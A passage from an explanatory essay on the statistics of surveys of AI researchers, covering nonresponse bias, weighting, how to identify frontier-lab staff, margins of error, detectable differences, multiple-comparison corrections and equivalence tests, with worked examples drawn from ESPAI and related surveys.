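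This is the best of the replies because it directly addresses the suspicion that activists produced the result. But researchers who consider the whole topic silly have probably thought little about it and may also be less willing to spend fifteen minutes on the survey. Respondents who had thought little about the topic may therefore not be typical of all researchers who had thought little about it.

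There is some evidence that people refuse because of their opinions. Besides Thomas Dietterich, who declined after reading the questions, 12 people used a link in the 2024 invitation to tell AI Impacts why they weren't taking part. Two of them mentioned, among other motives, wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts suggests that something like 10% of non-respondents could have refused for this reason, though it thinks the real figure is lower. If everyone who refused on principle would have given less than a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and other non-respondents think like respondents, the median would stay at 5% or above as long as principled refusers made up less than about 16% of non-respondents. Two out of 12 is 17%, but 12 people out of tens of thousands are far too few to show whether the real share is above or below 16%.

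People who disapprove of a survey sometimes answer it anyway. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. He later regretted taking part, but his answers are still in the data.

### Why these replies don't carry over to frontier labs

The replies to concerns about self-selection give reasonable support to the view that the pooled median doesn't just reflect a worried minority. They give much less support to an estimate of what frontier-lab staff think, and some of them are weaker when applied to that group.

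A vague invitation limits self-selection best when recipients don't recognise the sender. AI Impacts supposes that recognition is probably stronger in industry than in academia. It notes that industry respondents still gave a median risk of at least 5%, but that figure also comes only from people who chose to answer. Frontier-lab staff seem especially likely to have known what kind of questions to expect, since many of them follow debates about AI risk closely.

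The check on people who had thought little about the social impact of very advanced AI has a similar problem. It is reassuring about typical conference authors, who may not have thought much about the subject. But someone whose employer is trying to build such systems probably has. Restricting the sample to people who had thought little would tend to remove the frontier-lab respondents, so the result is little evidence of whether they were typical of their colleagues.

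If frontier-lab staff behaved like other respondents, few of them dropped out, but this covers only people who had started the survey. Christiano's argument from the size of typical selection effects could also apply to them, but it is a judgement about what is usual, and he made it about a mixed population of researchers invited to a survey on progress in AI. Because of commercial secrecy or fear of embarrassing an employer, the decision to respond could depend more on a person's opinions in a lab than in a university department. The replies are therefore not enough to dismiss self-selection bias in an estimate for frontier-lab staff.

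### What weighting can correct

Another commenter on the forum asked for an attempt to correct the results by weighting, but expected the effect to be small. If industry researchers make up a smaller share of respondents than of the people invited, the analyst can count each industry response a little more and each non-industry response a little less.

In the earlier example, industry makes up 28% of the people contacted but only 18% of respondents. Weighting to correct this would count each industry respondent as about 1.54 people and everyone else as about 0.88. Suppose industry respondents average 45% on a question and other respondents average 40%. The unweighted average is 40.9% and the weighted average is 41.4%, a difference of half a point. Weighting would change the pooled average by two points only if industry respondents differed from the rest by 20 points.

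The large difference in participation had little effect on the headline numbers because industry staff were a minority of the people invited. Correcting their share by 10 percentage points moves the overall average by only a tenth of the difference between the two groups' average answers.

But this kind of weighting doesn't change the industry average. Every industry respondent gets the same extra weight, so their average is 45% before and after. Suppose that industry researchers who did not answer would have averaged 60%. With a 10% response rate, the true industry average is then about 58%, but the weighted estimate is still 45%. The pooled estimate is also too low. If the other respondents are typical of their group, the true pooled average is about 45%, but weighting raises the estimate only to 41.4%.

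Finer categories could help somewhat. An analyst who knew the citation counts and regions of all the invited industry researchers could weight on those too, which would correct the industry average for having too few senior people. It would not correct for any difference in views between respondents and non-respondents with the same employer, region and citation count. Some categories would also be almost empty, so the few respondents in them would each count for many others.

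Weighting depends on the assumption that people in a category who did not answer think like those who did. A common argument that industry's low participation is harmless depends on the same assumption. Grace and colleagues checked whether the characteristics they had looked up were related to respondents' beliefs about when very advanced AI will arrive and how it will turn out. Most showed no statistically significant relationship. This check cannot establish that the missing industry researchers would have left the results unchanged, because it includes only respondents' beliefs. That conclusion requires assuming, rather than showing, that answering is unrelated to opinion within each group.

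The argument is stronger for the two groups in which the team did find differences. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about a tenth of either sample. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected AI to surpass people at every task 11 years earlier than others did. Since people in Asia were slightly less likely to answer, AI Impacts infers that an unbiased survey would show earlier dates. AI Impacts calls comparisons like these heuristic evidence, which seems right, because they indicate the direction of bias only for known imbalances.

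### Reaching people who did not answer

To avoid this circularity, a survey team needs opinions from people who would not normally reply. The commenter lilly proposed inviting a random 4,000 researchers and offering each $100. If that doubled the response rate to 30%, the payments would total $120,000, less than the roughly $138,000 lilly estimated for the 2023 survey. Christiano, who disagreed with much of the criticism, thought this could be a good way to measure nonresponse bias. AI Impacts also lists paying some people much more than $50 as a possible improvement.

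Offering payment has had mixed effects on response rates so far. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that, before the main mailing, the team offered $50 to one randomly chosen group of 1,003 people and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then extended the offer to everyone. But Grace told the forum that offering $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate. Lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant.

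The pilot could also compare the opinions of the paid and unpaid groups. If payment brings in people who would otherwise have ignored the survey, and those people think differently, the two groups' average answers should differ. The comparison would have to use answers given before the unpaid group was offered money. Each group would probably contain only 100 to 200 people, so the pilot could detect only a large difference.

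Paying respondents could make the pooled results more reliable but reduce industry's share of them. Christiano noted that payment reduces selection by opinion, because some people take part for the money whatever they think of AI, but that it may especially attract academics and junior employees. Respondents were paid $50 for a survey with a median length of 16 minutes, or nearly $190 an hour. That is a lot for a doctoral student but probably much less tempting to a senior engineer at a frontier lab.

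### Why frontier-lab staff might not answer

Industry's low participation has several plausible explanations, and ESPAI wasn't designed to tell them apart. The National Academies' *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) lists general reasons why people refuse surveys, including demands on their time and privacy, their attitude to surveys in general, and how much the topic matters to them. Some refusals may be random.

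Lack of time is the explanation with the most direct support, but that support comes from one person. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She expected surveys like this to attract junior people who get less email, which fits the lower response rate among well-cited authors. If frontier-lab staff ignore the survey for the same reason, fewer of them will answer. This would bias the results only if the busiest people hold different views, which they might if they work most closely with the newest models.

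Confidentiality could distort the results more. An employee who has seen an unreleased model may worry that a forecast would reveal something confidential. The ESPAI team told recipients that it would anonymise the results, but someone who fears breaking an agreement with an employer may not want to rely on that. If the people with the most striking private information are the most careful, the survey would miss the knowledge that makes frontier-lab opinions interesting. Company rules on speaking to outsiders might also keep these people in particular from responding, or might stop all employees equally. These are hypotheses, and the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show that at least some frontier-company employees are willing to state their views publicly.

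Interest in the subject could instead raise the response rate of people who work on frontier models above the 10% for industry as a whole. They may care more about a survey on the future of AI than an academic who studies an unrelated branch of machine learning does, and people are more likely to answer surveys that interest them.

A survey team could measure the response rate of frontier-lab staff without asking any new questions. It already knows which addresses it wrote to, and it has matched samples of respondents and non-respondents to public records. If it sorted a larger sample by current employer, it could calculate a response rate for each frontier lab, or for all of them together where the numbers are small. This would show how many lab employees did not respond, though not what they think.

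## Who counts as industry: employer labels and frontier-lab builders

To calculate a response rate or an average for industry, a survey team has to decide who works in industry. It can ask people, look them up online, or read the affiliations printed on their papers. The main surveys use different methods and categories, and none reports which respondents build frontier models.

### How the surveys assign people to a sector

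*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents to the UCL team's survey said they worked in "university or research organisations". A combined 23% worked in industry or "government / public sector", though the team separates these two groups in its analysis.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, also appears to have asked respondents where they worked. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes Pew's survey of 1,013 experts living in the United States and compares those at "colleges or universities" with those at "private companies or businesses". Too few respondents worked for nonprofits, for government or for themselves to report those groups separately.

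Pew Research Center's company group is probably broader than ESPAI's. Pew invited authors and speakers from 21 conferences, including NeurIPS and business events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. It counted people as experts if they worked on AI's business applications, social impacts or ethics, according to its *Q&A* about the study. A bank executive who gave a talk on fraud detection could therefore be one of its private-company experts.

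Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues looked up each respondent's "workplace type" in public sources for their 2019 survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and allowed one person to count as both academic and industry. Grace and colleagues also used public data to guess where people worked when they compared 2023 respondents with non-respondents. Their paper gives separate median answers for "Industry" and "Academia", but not the number of people in each group or how the team assigned them. The team might have used the same guesses, or the demographics question that AI Impacts put at the end of the questionnaire.

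Looking up people's employers also works for those who never answered the survey. Asking people directly gives more current information, which was especially useful for the UCL survey because some of the papers used to compile its list were more than four years old. Affiliations printed on papers are the easiest to collect but go out of date when someone changes jobs.

None of the four teams publishes results by named employer or separates model builders from their colleagues. The UCL survey came closest by asking "to what extent does your job involve AI?", to which 75% of respondents answered "mostly", but both an engineer at a frontier lab and a social scientist who studies AI could give that answer. Zhang and colleagues asked how much respondents trusted OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, but divided workplaces only into academia and industry, so readers can't tell how much each company's own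 staff trusted it.

### Hard cases

The table shows how each method would probably classify five kinds of people, and whether they are frontier-lab builders as defined here.

| Person | Printed affiliation | Web search | Own answer | Frontier-lab builder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor with a part-time post at a frontier lab | University, company or both | University, company or both | Depends on whether the question allows two answers | Only if the company work involves building models |
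| Doctoral student whose paper came from an internship | Often the company | University | University | Not after the internship |
| Author who left a university to train models at a frontier lab | University | Company, if the person's web page is up to date | Company | Yes |
| Policy or product researcher at a frontier lab | Company | Company | Company | No |
| Engineer who trains models at a smaller company | Company | Company | Company | No |

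Respondents who work in both academia and industry are common enough to affect the results. In the 2019 survey, 80% of respondents worked in academia and 35% in industry, so at least 15% worked in both. They count towards both the academic and industry averages, which makes the two more alike. Suppose company-only researchers differed from university-only researchers by 10 points on some question, and those who did both were halfway between. The survey would then show a gap of about 7 points.

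Whether industry seems underrepresented can depend on how a survey classifies people who hold both industry and academic posts. Zhang and colleagues compared their respondents with a random sample of 446 non-respondents. People with an industry post made up 35% of respondents and 36% of non-respondents, so they seem to have responded about as often as everyone else. But people without an academic post made up 20% of respondents and 32% of non-respondents, so they seem underrepresented.

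That is very close to the 61% that Grace and colleagues found for industry in 2023. If the ESPAI team classed everyone with a university post as academic, the two surveys agree, and it is researchers who work only for companies who rarely answer. Most frontier-lab builders presumably work only for companies.

Former interns are hard to classify. A student who spent a summer at Google may list Google as their affiliation on the resulting paper but be back at university when the survey invitation arrives. "Academia" is then the correct label, though the student may know more about how a frontier lab works than most industry respondents.

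A survey needs to record both employer and role to identify frontier-lab builders. Every method correctly puts the policy researcher and the engineer at a smaller company in industry. But an analyst would mistake the policy researcher for a frontier-lab builder if the survey recorded only employers, and would make the same mistake about the engineer if it recorded only roles. The analyst also has to decide which companies are frontier labs. Teams such as Alibaba's Qwen are borderline, and the right list changes over time.

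Two short questions would settle most of these cases. A survey could first ask which employer respondents spend the most time doing research for, adapting Zhang and colleagues' question, "In which country do you spend the most time doing research?" It could then ask whether they work directly on training or developing that employer's most capable models.

### How a small group disappears into an average

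Even if every label were correct, the industry average would reveal little about frontier-lab builders if they were a small part of industry. Let q be the share of industry respondents who are builders. Suppose that everyone else, in industry and academia alike, gives an average answer of m, and that builders average D more. Then:

industry average = q(m + D) + (1 − q)m = m + qD

The academic average is m, so the gap between industry and academia is qD. The same formula works for percentages, because the percentage of people who say yes is the average when each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0.

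Suppose 60% of builders agree with a statement, compared with 40% of everyone else, and builders make up a tenth of industry respondents. Then 42% of industry respondents agree, only 2 points more than academics. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, a survey would need roughly 10,000 respondents in each group, several times the 2023 ESPAI's total. About 1,000 of the industry respondents would be builders. If the survey had identified them, about 100 builders and 100 academics would have been enough to detect the 20-point difference.

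Outdated labels shrink the gap further. If a share r of the people labelled academic have since become frontier-lab builders, the academic average also rises, and the gap becomes (q − r)D. If r is 2%, the 2-point gap falls to 1.6 points.

The formula so far assumes that the rest of industry agrees with academia. If other industry respondents differ from academics by E points, and builders differ from academics by D points, the gap becomes:

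gap = qD + (1 − q)E

If builders are 20 points above academics and the rest of industry is 2.2 points below, the two differences cancel and industry matches academia almost exactly. A 2-point gap could also appear if builders agree with academics and the rest of industry is 2.2 points higher. The overall gap between industry and academia therefore doesn't show how far builders differ from academics.

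Similar answers from industry and academia therefore don't show whether frontier-lab builders differ greatly from everyone else, since the results would look much the same either way. Similar answers would rule out more if q, the share of industry respondents who are builders, were larger. If half of industry respondents were builders, and the rest of industry agreed with academics, a 20-point difference would produce a 10-point gap, which a survey with about 400 people in each group could probably detect. The four surveys don't report q, and the value of 0.1 used here is only an illustration.

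An analyst who knew q could estimate the builders' difference by dividing the observed gap by q, but this also divides the margin of error by q. If q is 0.1, a gap of 2 points with a margin of error of 3 becomes an estimated difference of 20 points with a margin of error of 30, so builders could be anywhere from 10 points below everyone else to 50 points above.

### Why medians can miss a minority completely

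Medians don't follow the qD formula. A median depends on the order of the answers, so raising an answer that is already above the middle doesn't change the median.

In a hypothetical survey, 100 industry respondents estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Ten are builders. Of the other 90, 35 answer 1%, 25 answer 5% and 30 answer 10%. The median for the whole group is 5% whatever the builders answer, but the mean is 13.6% if they all answer 90% and 4.6% if they all answer 0%.

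Real answers also bunch at round numbers, and some are very high. On one of the 2023 ESPAI's extinction questions, AI Impacts reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave large probabilities, but neither figure shows where those people worked. Grace and colleagues found that industry and academia had the same median on extinction risk, and they treat this as support for the claim that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk. Medians are suited to a claim about most researchers, but they are a poor way to check whether a tenth of one group disagrees with the rest.

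Means also cause problems on questions about dates. In 2023, the ESPAI team recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years, so one such answer among 1,000 would add 100,000 years to a simple average. The team instead fits a curve of the milestone's rising probability over time to each person's answers, then averages the curves.

The height of the averaged curve in a given year follows the formula. If builders gave a 70% chance of some milestone by 2040, everyone else gave 40%, and builders were a tenth of industry, the industry curve would be three percentage points above the academic one in 2040. The date at which the curve reaches 50%, the number most often quoted, has no such simple relationship to the builders' answers.

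### Privacy and small groups

Recording employers and roles would let researchers study builders separately, but publishing those details could identify people. Zhang and colleagues had promised respondents privacy and did not release their full data, explaining that the small population made it more likely that someone could recognise a respondent from individual answers. They published breakdowns by demographic group instead. The ESPAI team published anonymised individual answers online.

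Removing names is not enough to keep respondents anonymous when the remaining details are specific. Suppose 15 people from one lab answer, as in the earlier example. Three levels of seniority and five countries give 15 combinations, or an average of one respondent in each. Conference author lists are public, so a colleague could look up who at the lab fits a combination and then read that person's views on the employer's main product.

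Larger groups aren't always safe either. If a dataset showed that all four senior respondents at a lab put the risk of extinction above 10%, anyone who knew that a particular senior colleague had taken part would know that colleague's estimate was above 10%. Employees who foresee this might skip a question about their employer or ignore the survey, which would add to nonresponse.

A survey team can reduce the risk by keeping the detailed data private and publishing only averages for groups above a minimum size. It can also combine all frontier labs into one group, so that no single employer's results appear. But this would hide any disagreement between labs, and the combined result would mostly reflect the labs whose staff publish and answer surveys most often.

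## What different subgroup sizes can show

AI Impacts gave most questions in the 2023 ESPAI to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents, so few frontier-lab staff would have answered any particular question, even if the survey had recorded which respondents worked at those labs. The team also discarded some answers, such as those in which the probability of reaching a milestone fell over time.

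The table shows how many answers would come from frontier-lab staff if they made up an assumed 3% of respondents. The answer totals come from Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts' page on the 2023 survey.

| Question | Usable answers | Lab staff, if 3% | Margin of error near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any question | 2,778 | 83 | ±11 points |
| Long-run impact of human-level AI | 2,704 | 81 | ±11 |
| When AI will do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,714 | 51 | ±14 |
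| When AI will be able to do every job | 774 | 23 | ±20 |
| Chance that AI causes extinction within 100 years | 655 | 20 | ±22 |
| Whether AI research could set off an explosion in technological progress | 299 | 9 | ±33 |
| When AI will manage one particular task | About 250 | 7 or 8 | ±36 |

Random allocation makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them. Pooling similar questions could recover some precision. Nearly everyone answered one of three versions of the extinction question, so pooling them would give about 79 lab staff instead of 20. But one version covers only the next 100 years, and another covers only extinction caused by people failing to control AI. The median answer was 10% for the version about control and 5% for the other two.

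### Margins of error

A margin of error shows how far a percentage could be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a random sample, the usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of respondents who give a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. The factor of 1.96 gives a 95% interval, meaning about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true share.

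If about half of 25 lab employees agree with a statement, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 25), or about 20 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. Percentages from interviews with 25 researchers would be just as imprecise.

The margin of error is about 10 points with 100 respondents and 5 points with 400, so halving it takes four times as many respondents. The margin is smaller when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 10% of 100 respondents agree, for example, it is 6 points. None of these figures allows for bias, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

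### The smallest gap a survey can detect

Comparing lab staff with other researchers is harder than estimating the views of lab staff alone, because chance affects both groups' results. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a survey would have an 80% chance of finding statistically significant:

minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The part after 2.8 is the standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between random samples. A measured gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. But if the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall below that threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate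 an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, uses the same rule.

For 25 lab staff and 1,000 other respondents, with answers near 50%, the calculation is:

standard error = √(0.25 × (1/25 + 1/1,000)) = 0.101

minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × 0.101 = 0.28, or 28 points

The minimum detectable difference is 15 points with 100 lab staff and 8 points with 400. With 25 lab staff, surveying more academics would barely help. Even with a million academics, the minimum detectable difference would be 28 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

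A survey can by chance detect a gap that is too small for it to detect reliably, but it will then exaggerate the gap's size. Suppose the true gap is 10 points and the survey includes 25 lab staff. The chance of a significant result is about 17%. A measured gap must be at least 20 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction is at least twice the true gap, and the average significant result is about 25 points. If journalists and researchers mainly report significant differences, small surveys will make the groups seem further apart than they are.

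Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed about this many lab staff for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Their 51 experts on AI safety and governance included 25 from AI labs, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society. Participants rated 50 proposed practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On whether labs should scrutinise one another, lab staff averaged 1.2 and academics 0.3. On notifying a government body before deploying a powerful model, lab staff averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5.

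Neither difference was statistically significant, even though a one-point gap is a quarter of the scale. If ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, which is a guess, a single comparison of 25 lab staff with 13 academics would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.96 points. Correcting for 50 such comparisons could raise the gap needed for the same chance of detection to about 1.4 points. Schuett and colleagues warn that tests on groups this small may miss real differences.

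### Medians and rare answers

Surveys often report the median forecast, and the sorted answers give a confidence interval for it. If 20 people are drawn at random, the true median lies between the 6th and 15th lowest answers in about 96% of samples. Each person has a 50% chance of answering below the true median, like a coin landing heads. The chance of fewer than six heads in 20 tosses is about 2%, and so is the chance of fewer than six tails.

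The distance between those answers depends on how much people disagree, and AI researchers disagree a lot. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers of people surveyed in 2023 who estimated the number of years until AI had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was 20 years, but 15% said seven or less and 15% said 50 or more. If lab staff disagreed as much, a typical interval for the median of 20 of them would run from roughly 11 to 33 years. That would be too wide to show whether their forecasts were ten years earlier than everyone else's.

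With 100 respondents, the interval runs from the 40th answer to the 61st, which would be roughly 16 to 25 years on the same question.

Small samples are also bad at ruling out rare opinions. Suppose none of 16 lab employees say that their company should stop developing AI. The share of staff who hold that view could still be as high as about 21%, because if it were, there would be a 2.5% chance of finding nobody among 16 people:

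(1 − 0.206)¹⁶ = 0.025

The 2.5% is the usual allowance at each end of a two-sided 95% interval. The same upper limit is about 14% if none of 25 people hold the view, 4% if none of 100 do, and 1% if none of 400 do. The ordinary margin-of-error formula wrongly gives a margin of zero in all these cases.

One positive answer also leaves a wide range of uncertainty. If one respondent out of 20 holds a view, the 95% interval for the share of the whole group that holds it runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The answer does show that at least one person in the group holds the view, which can matter if people have claimed that nobody does.

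### Testing many questions and subgroups

If a survey compares two groups on 20 unrelated questions and they really agree on all of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one difference will be statistically significant. ESPAI has far more than 20 questions, and an analyst can divide respondents by employer, region, seniority and field. Someone who looks through all the combinations will almost certainly find a striking difference.

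The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Schuett and colleagues used, guards against this. An analyst ranks the results from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 20, the next below 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on. The first result that misses its threshold, and every result after it, counts as not significant.

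The Holm–Bonferroni correction can leave few of a list of findings significant. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for 39 milestones, using the respondents who were asked for a number of years. Thirteen differences had p-values below 0.05, all towards earlier dates. Chance alone would produce about two, so forecasts in general very probably became earlier. But applying the correction to the 39 p-values would leave only one significant change, the one for AI that can do every task. The next smallest p-value, for writing a bestselling novel, is 0.0038, and it would have to be below about 0.0013 to remain significant.

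Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the minimum detectable difference. With 100 lab staff and 1,000 others, the threshold for the strongest of 20 results would raise it from 15 percentage points to about 20. Survey teams can avoid some of this increase by choosing one or two main comparisons before they see the data.

### Weights and like-minded colleagues

Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in a sample, because the result depends more on a few people. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

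effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Suppose 25 lab staff include only five senior researchers, and an analyst gives each of the five a weight of 4 to match their true share of the company. The other 20 have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 40 and their squares to 100, so the effective sample size is 1,600 ÷ 100, or 16. The margin of error grows from 20 points to about 25. If all 25 had the same weight, however large, the margin of error for their average would stay at 20 points.

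Colleagues can also resemble one another. Five people who work on the same team and discuss AI over lunch may tell a survey less than five people from different teams would. The effective sample size is then:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of respondents per team, and ρ measures how similar teammates' answers are, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers' answers to 1 if they are always the same. With 25 respondents from five teams and a ρ of 0.2, the effective sample size is about 14, and the margin of error is 26 percentage points.

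This correction isn't needed if a survey draws individuals at random from the whole company and they decide independently whether to answer. It matters when people join in groups, for example because one co-author mentions the survey to the others. AI Impacts says a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had received an invitation, which suggests participation isn't completely independent. A handful of people would have little effect on a sample of 2,778 but could matter much more in a subgroup of 20.

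Several answers from the same person raise a similar problem. Schuett and colleagues report that lab staff agreed with the proposed practices more than academics did overall (averages of 1.54 and 1.16, p < 0.001). They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every observation in one group with every observation in the other. With one observation per person, groups of 25 and 13 give only 325 pairs, so the test statistic, U, could not exceed 325. The paper gives a U of 325,295, which is possible only if each rating was counted as a separate observation.

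Someone who likes regulation will tend to rate many of the 50 practices highly, so one person's ratings aren't independent of each other. The 51 participants gave 2,285 ratings, or about 45 each. If the correlation between ratings from the same person were just 0.1, those ratings would contain about as much information as 420 independent ones. The difference between lab staff and academics may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the p-value.

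### Differences in question wording

In 2023, the ESPAI team randomly gave respondents one of two kinds of question. Half estimated the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible after a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40. For AI that can do every task, the first version led to a forecast of 17 years and the second to 34.

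A small subgroup may by chance be given one version of the question more often than the other. If 12 of 20 lab staff had to name years while other researchers were split evenly between the versions, the lab staff's forecast would be almost two years earlier even if the two groups had identical views. An analyst can prevent this by comparing the groups within each version and then averaging the two gaps.

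Comparing lab staff in one survey with academics in another is riskier than comparing them within one survey, because the two groups may have answered differently worded questions. The 2023 ESPAI's forecasts were 24 years for AI that can do every task but 93 years for AI that can do every occupation. If one survey asked lab staff about tasks and another asked academics about occupations, a gap of nearly 70 years could appear between groups that agreed completely. A larger sample would make this misleading gap look more certain without removing it.

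### Testing whether a gap has changed

Because ESPAI repeats its questions, someone might use it to test whether industry and academic answers are diverging. Detecting a change in the gap takes much more data than finding a gap in one year, because it depends on four uncertain averages (two groups in each of two years). The change may also be smaller than the gap.

If 50% of academics and 60% of industry researchers agree with a statement, a survey would need about 390 people in each group, or roughly 780 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap. If the gap grows to 15 points by the next survey, each survey would need about 3,140 people in each group for the same chance of detecting the five-point change. That is around 12,500 people across the two surveys, or 16 times the 780 needed to detect the original gap.

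*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* bases the 16 on a change half as large as the original gap. The estimated change has twice the standard error that the gap would have if all the respondents went into a single comparison, so the change is a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Making up that factor of four in precision takes 4², or 16, times the data. If the change were as large as the original gap, it would take only four times the data.

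Checking each survey separately for a significant gap between industry and academia doesn't show whether the gap changed. One year's gap might be 8 points and the next year's 12, each with a margin of error of 10 points. Only the second is statistically significant, so a reader might conclude that industry and academia had diverged. But the measured change is only 4 points, with a margin of about 14. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes this as a common error in psychology, where researchers claim that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other isn't.

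### Sampling a large share of a small population

The formulas so far assume that respondents are a small part of the group they represent. If a survey reaches much of the group, there are fewer unsampled people left to be uncertain about. The finite population correction allows for this by multiplying the margin of error by:

√((N − n) / (N − 1))

The finite population correction is √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the population size and n is the number of respondents. If 300 people respond out of a population of 2,000, the correction is √(1,700 / 1,999), or 0.92. This reduces the margin of error by about 8%, from 5.7 percentage points to 5.2.

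The finite population correction, which reduces the margin of error when a survey samples a large share of a group, could help with frontier labs, whose research staff number in the hundreds or thousands. If a survey sampled 40 people from a lab team of 50, the correction would reduce the margin of error from 15 points to 7.

But the correction is valid only if the respondents were drawn at random. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 people chose to answer and 150 of them said yes. The other 1,700 could all say yes or all say no, so without an assumption about them the true share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. If half the respondents in the team of 50 said yes, the range is 40% to 60%, because only ten people are missing. Reaching nearly everyone therefore limits the error from self-selection, which the correction doesn't account for.

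### No significant difference and similarity

A survey may find no significant difference between two groups either because they think alike or because it included too few people to detect a difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner write in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that treating such a result as proof of "no difference" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that 108 articles in one psychology journal had used the words "no effect", and that almost all of them based this claim on a nonsignificant result.

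Surveys of AI researchers make similar inferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) presents forecasts from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, which gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. The corresponding date in the 2016 survey was 2058. The paper finds no significant difference between the two and concludes that this "shows stability" in forecasts. A lack of significance doesn't show stability, though the dates are close enough that forecasts may well have been stable. The same paper also reports that people who took part in both surveys moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076.

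Grace and colleagues found that citation counts had no significant effect on forecasts, but this finding has the same weakness. They divided respondents by citation count into four groups of 53 to 63 people. On a yes-or-no question, a comparison of the most and least cited groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 27 percentage points or more.

An equivalence test can show that two groups are similar. The analyst first decides how large a gap would matter, say 10 points in either direction, preferably before seeing the data. Lakens recommends the two one-sided tests procedure, which tests whether the data rule out a gap larger than that, with one test in each direction. They do if the entire 90% interval for the gap lies between −10 and +10. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error.

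Suppose a survey finds a 3-point gap between 100 lab staff and 1,000 other researchers, with a 90% interval from about −6 to +12. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes gaps larger than 10 points, so the survey hasn't shown that the groups are similar either. With 1,000 people in each group, the same gap would have an interval from about −1 to +7, which would be enough to call the groups similar by the 10-point standard.

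Showing similarity takes slightly more people than showing a difference of the same size. Lakens gives a formula for the number needed in each group, assuming the true gap is zero:

n = 2 × (zα + zβ/2)² ÷ Δ²

Δ is the largest gap that would count as similar, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of showing similarity at the usual error rate, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.28. A yes-or-no answer near 50% has a standard deviation of 50 points, so a 10-point limit is 0.2 standard deviations. That limit requires 429 people per group, and a 5-point limit requires 1,713. With only 25 lab staff, even a measured gap of zero would have a 90% interval of about ±17 points, so the survey could not show similarity to within 10 points.

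### Claims that each sample size can support

The table applies these calculations to a frontier-lab subgroup that answers a yes-or-no question alongside 1,000 other researchers. The detectable gaps and similarity limits assume an 80% chance of success and that about half of respondents answer yes. The last column allows for up to five percentage points of bias in the lab result or in the gap between the groups. With 400 lab staff, a five-point bias is as large as the margin of error from chance, so surveying more people would help less than finding out who is missing from the survey.

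| Lab staff who answer | Claims a random sample can support | Claims it cannot support | With up to five points of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | At least one person holds a view. Most staff hold it, if 9 of the 10 do. | A useful percentage, or a gap from other researchers of less than about 45 points | 9 of 10 is still enough to show a majority. A gap must be about 50 points. |
| About 25 | Most staff hold a view, if at least 18 do. Lab staff differ from others, if the true gap is about 28 points. | Similarity to other researchers within 10 points, or a median date precise to a few years | A majority needs 20 of 25. A gap must be about 33 points. |
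| About 100 | Most staff hold a view, if at least 61 do. A gap of about 15 points, or similarity within about 15 points. | A gap of 5 to 10 points, or a change of 10 points in the gap between two surveys | A majority needs 66 of 100. A gap must be about 20 points, and similarity holds only within about 20. |
| About 400 | Most staff hold a view, if a little over 55% do. A gap of about 8 points, or similarity within about 9 points. | A gap of 2 or 3 points, or small differences between individual labs | A majority needs about 60%. A gap must be about 13 points, and similarity holds only within about 14. |

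## What comparisons of industry and academic respondents have found

The most detailed published comparisons of industry and academic AI researchers come from the 2023 ESPAI and the UCL survey. The two groups gave similar answers to most of the questions compared.

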